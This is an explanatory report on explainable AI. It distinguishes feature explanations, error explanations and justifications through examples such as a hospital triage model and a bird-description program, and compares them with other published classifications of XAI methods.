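Suppose a network that reads patients' notes has an internal feature researchers have labelled "smoker". If they say the network relied on this feature, they are making two claims. One is that the feature affected the score, which they can test by changing the feature. The other is that the feature is active when a patient smokes, which compares something inside the network with the truth about patients, much as an error explanation does.

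If the feature really responds to the word "cough", the label may work well while most coughing patients are smokers. In a flu outbreak it would become misleading, even though the network hadn't changed. A pure feature explanation should stay true when the facts about patients change, so only the claim about the score counts as one. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers also want to know how a model transforms and combines information, not just what information it represents.

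The same problem is harder to see with ordinary inputs. "His age lowered his score" is false for the man whose record has the wrong date of birth, because the model used the recorded age rather than his real one.

### Evidence that the learner already has

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) introduced the bird-identification program mentioned earlier. The paper classes it as a justification system, as do Park and colleagues, but the program takes as input both the predicted species and 8,192 numbers from inside a bird classifier. *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision* (2017) instead treats it as an attempt to explain why a classifier chose a species.

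The program learned to write from people's descriptions of birds, not explanations of how to identify them. Training also rewarded it for writing sentences that let a second program guess the species. The second program guessed correctly from 59 per cent of these sentences, compared with 22 per cent of those from a system that described the picture without being given the species. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the first program's sentences slightly higher, on average, than those of four alternatives.

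A program can write a sentence typical of a species while making little use of the picture. When Hendricks and colleagues gave their program pictures of a cliff swallow and a Baltimore oriole, both labelled "painted bunting", it mentioned colours that the birds did not have. The picture still had some influence, since the colours the program gave the oriole were close to the real ones.

The explanation "This is a western grebe because it has red eyes" needs two checks, since it could pass either and fail the other. You check whether it is a good reason by finding out whether the bird's eyes are red and whether red eyes distinguish grebes from similar birds. You check whether it describes the classifier by changing the eye colour in the picture and seeing whether the label changes.

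Even if the classifier did not use the eyes, they are in the picture it received, so they are not an outside feature. The three definitions do not cover a good reason based on a feature that the learner received but did not use. Such a reason deserves the same weight as one based on an outside feature, but only after someone has checked that the learner did not use the feature.

Systems that look up evidence before they answer create a similar difficulty, because whether a feature is "outside" depends on which system made the decision. Once a fact-checking program bases its verdict on the evidence it finds, that evidence is one of its inputs, just as blood oxygen would be if the hospital added it to the triage rule. The evidence may be as closely connected with the truth as before, but it is no longer an independent reason to accept the output.

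In Li's pipeline, one language model writes explanations of patterns in the data, another uses them to make predictions, and a third revises the instructions to make the explanations and predictions agree. The pipeline predicted more accurately than versions without explanations, which suggests that the predicting model uses them. But Li calls an explanation faithful if it matches the true relationships in the data. By that standard, "asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous" could be faithful even if the predicting model did not use it.

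### Training examples and the causes of errors

Some methods explain an output by listing the training examples that influenced it most. Sheh and Monteath give a simple example of a robot that takes the long way around a building and explains, "Because Fred told me to go that way last week." Fred's instruction is part of the learning pipeline, not a feature of the present case.

Explanations by training examples concern the learner's history, which the three kinds don't cover, rather than the learned function f. If someone typed the numbers 0.10, 0.20 and −0.08 into a computer, the resulting program would have the same feature explanations as the triage model, but no training patient would have influenced it.

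The same examples can also serve as evidence about the case, but they may explain the output well and be poor evidence, or the reverse. The asthmatics who survived in intensive care correctly explain where the triage model's −0.08 came from, but they are no reason to think the woman will be safe at home.

Explanations of *why* a learner errs combine more than one kind. If you say that a system mistook a turtle for a weapon because of the pattern on its shell, you make one claim about the truth (it was a turtle) and another about the learner (it relied on the pattern). To check both claims together, you would change the pattern and see whether the system gave the right answer. A different wrong answer wouldn't be enough, and neither would finding that the system makes many mistakes with turtles.

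Sometimes a system errs because it lacks a feature. "The triage model wrongly sends some younger asthmatics home because it lacks their blood oxygen" combines a fact about the model's formula, a fact about who needs care and a feature outside the formula. The three kinds are still separate, but one sentence may need three different checks.

### Other ways to classify explanations

Researchers classify methods more often than explanations, and they have trouble agreeing. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) examined eleven papers, which sorted methods by how they work, by what they produce, by several separate dimensions, or by a mixture of these. Different papers listed LIME as a surrogate model, a simplification and a measure of feature importance, all of which can be true at once. But two papers contradicted each other. One classed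 DeepLIFT, but not integrated gradients, as working by altering inputs, and the other did the reverse.

Speith proposes combining the approaches and letting a method belong to several categories. *GFGE* (2026) reports that researchers still commonly organise methods by whether the model is readable on its own, whether the method explains one output or the whole model, and whether the method works on any type of model.

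The three kinds in this report apply to statements rather than methods, which avoids some of these disputes. LIME's list of important features is a feature explanation, but Lucic and colleagues also used such lists as the first step in explaining bad sales forecasts. However, the three kinds give little help to someone choosing software.

Several other classifications include things that the three kinds leave out. We can compare these classifications by asking where each would put the nurse's reason for sending the woman home, which is that her blood oxygen is normal.

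Sheh and Monteath use three dimensions: depth, scope and source. Depth covers the learner's history, and scope separates explanations of particular decisions from general lessons about the system. Source is whether the information came from the process that made the decision or from somewhere else. Source matters because a reading of the formula and an outsider's guess would both be feature explanations, and a user often can't tell them apart. However, the nurse's reason would count as "post-hoc rationalisation", along with a false excuse, because neither came from the decision process.

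Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, classifies explanations by what they help people to change.

- **Diagnostic** explanations identify what inside the model produced a particular output.
- **Expectation** explanations describe how the model generally behaves.
- **Explication** explanations make an output understandable to somebody.
- **Role** explanations justify giving the model its job.

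Yao argues that none of these can replace another, although they may depend on each other. For example, if a patient receives the wrong prescription, learning that a qualified doctor wrote it shows that the doctor was entitled to prescribe, but not what went wrong. Unlike the three kinds, Yao's classification covers whether people understand an explanation and whether a model should be in use at all. But it has no obvious place for the nurse's reason, because role explanations justify using the model rather than a particular output.

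Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, divide explanations by purpose. RED explanations help developers study and repair models, and BLUE ones address users' concerns about trust, law and ethics. They want more research on questioning models and less emphasis on justifying them. The three kinds ignore purpose, though the same Shapley values could help a developer find a fault or help a company reassure its customers. But the RED/BLUE division is too simple for someone contesting a decision, who is a BLUE user but wants to question the model. The nurse's reason would probably be BLUE, and so would a misleading reason that served the same purpose.

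Biecek and Samek also object to grading explanations of a tumour detector against the areas doctors marked. The objection depends on the difference between a justification and a feature explanation, because a doctor's mark shows where the evidence for a tumour is rather than what the detector used.

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, offers the most flexible scheme. It specifies both what someone wants to explain and what they use to explain it, choosing from the system in the world (S), the data (D), the learned function (F), the model that computes it (M) and the training procedure (O). For example,

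{M, O} → F

means using the model and its training to explain the learned function. The scheme has room for influential training examples, which belong to D, and for scientists who use a model to learn about the world, as in the search for genes. The nurse's reason uses only facts about the world to support a conclusion about the world, so Räz would call it an explanation without machine learning.

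Räz also includes theoretical questions. Many neural networks have so many adjustable numbers that we would expect them to memorise their training examples and fail on new ones. Yet they often do well on new examples, and nobody has fully explained why. An answer would apply to a whole class of learners, so it would not be a feature explanation, an error explanation or a justification.
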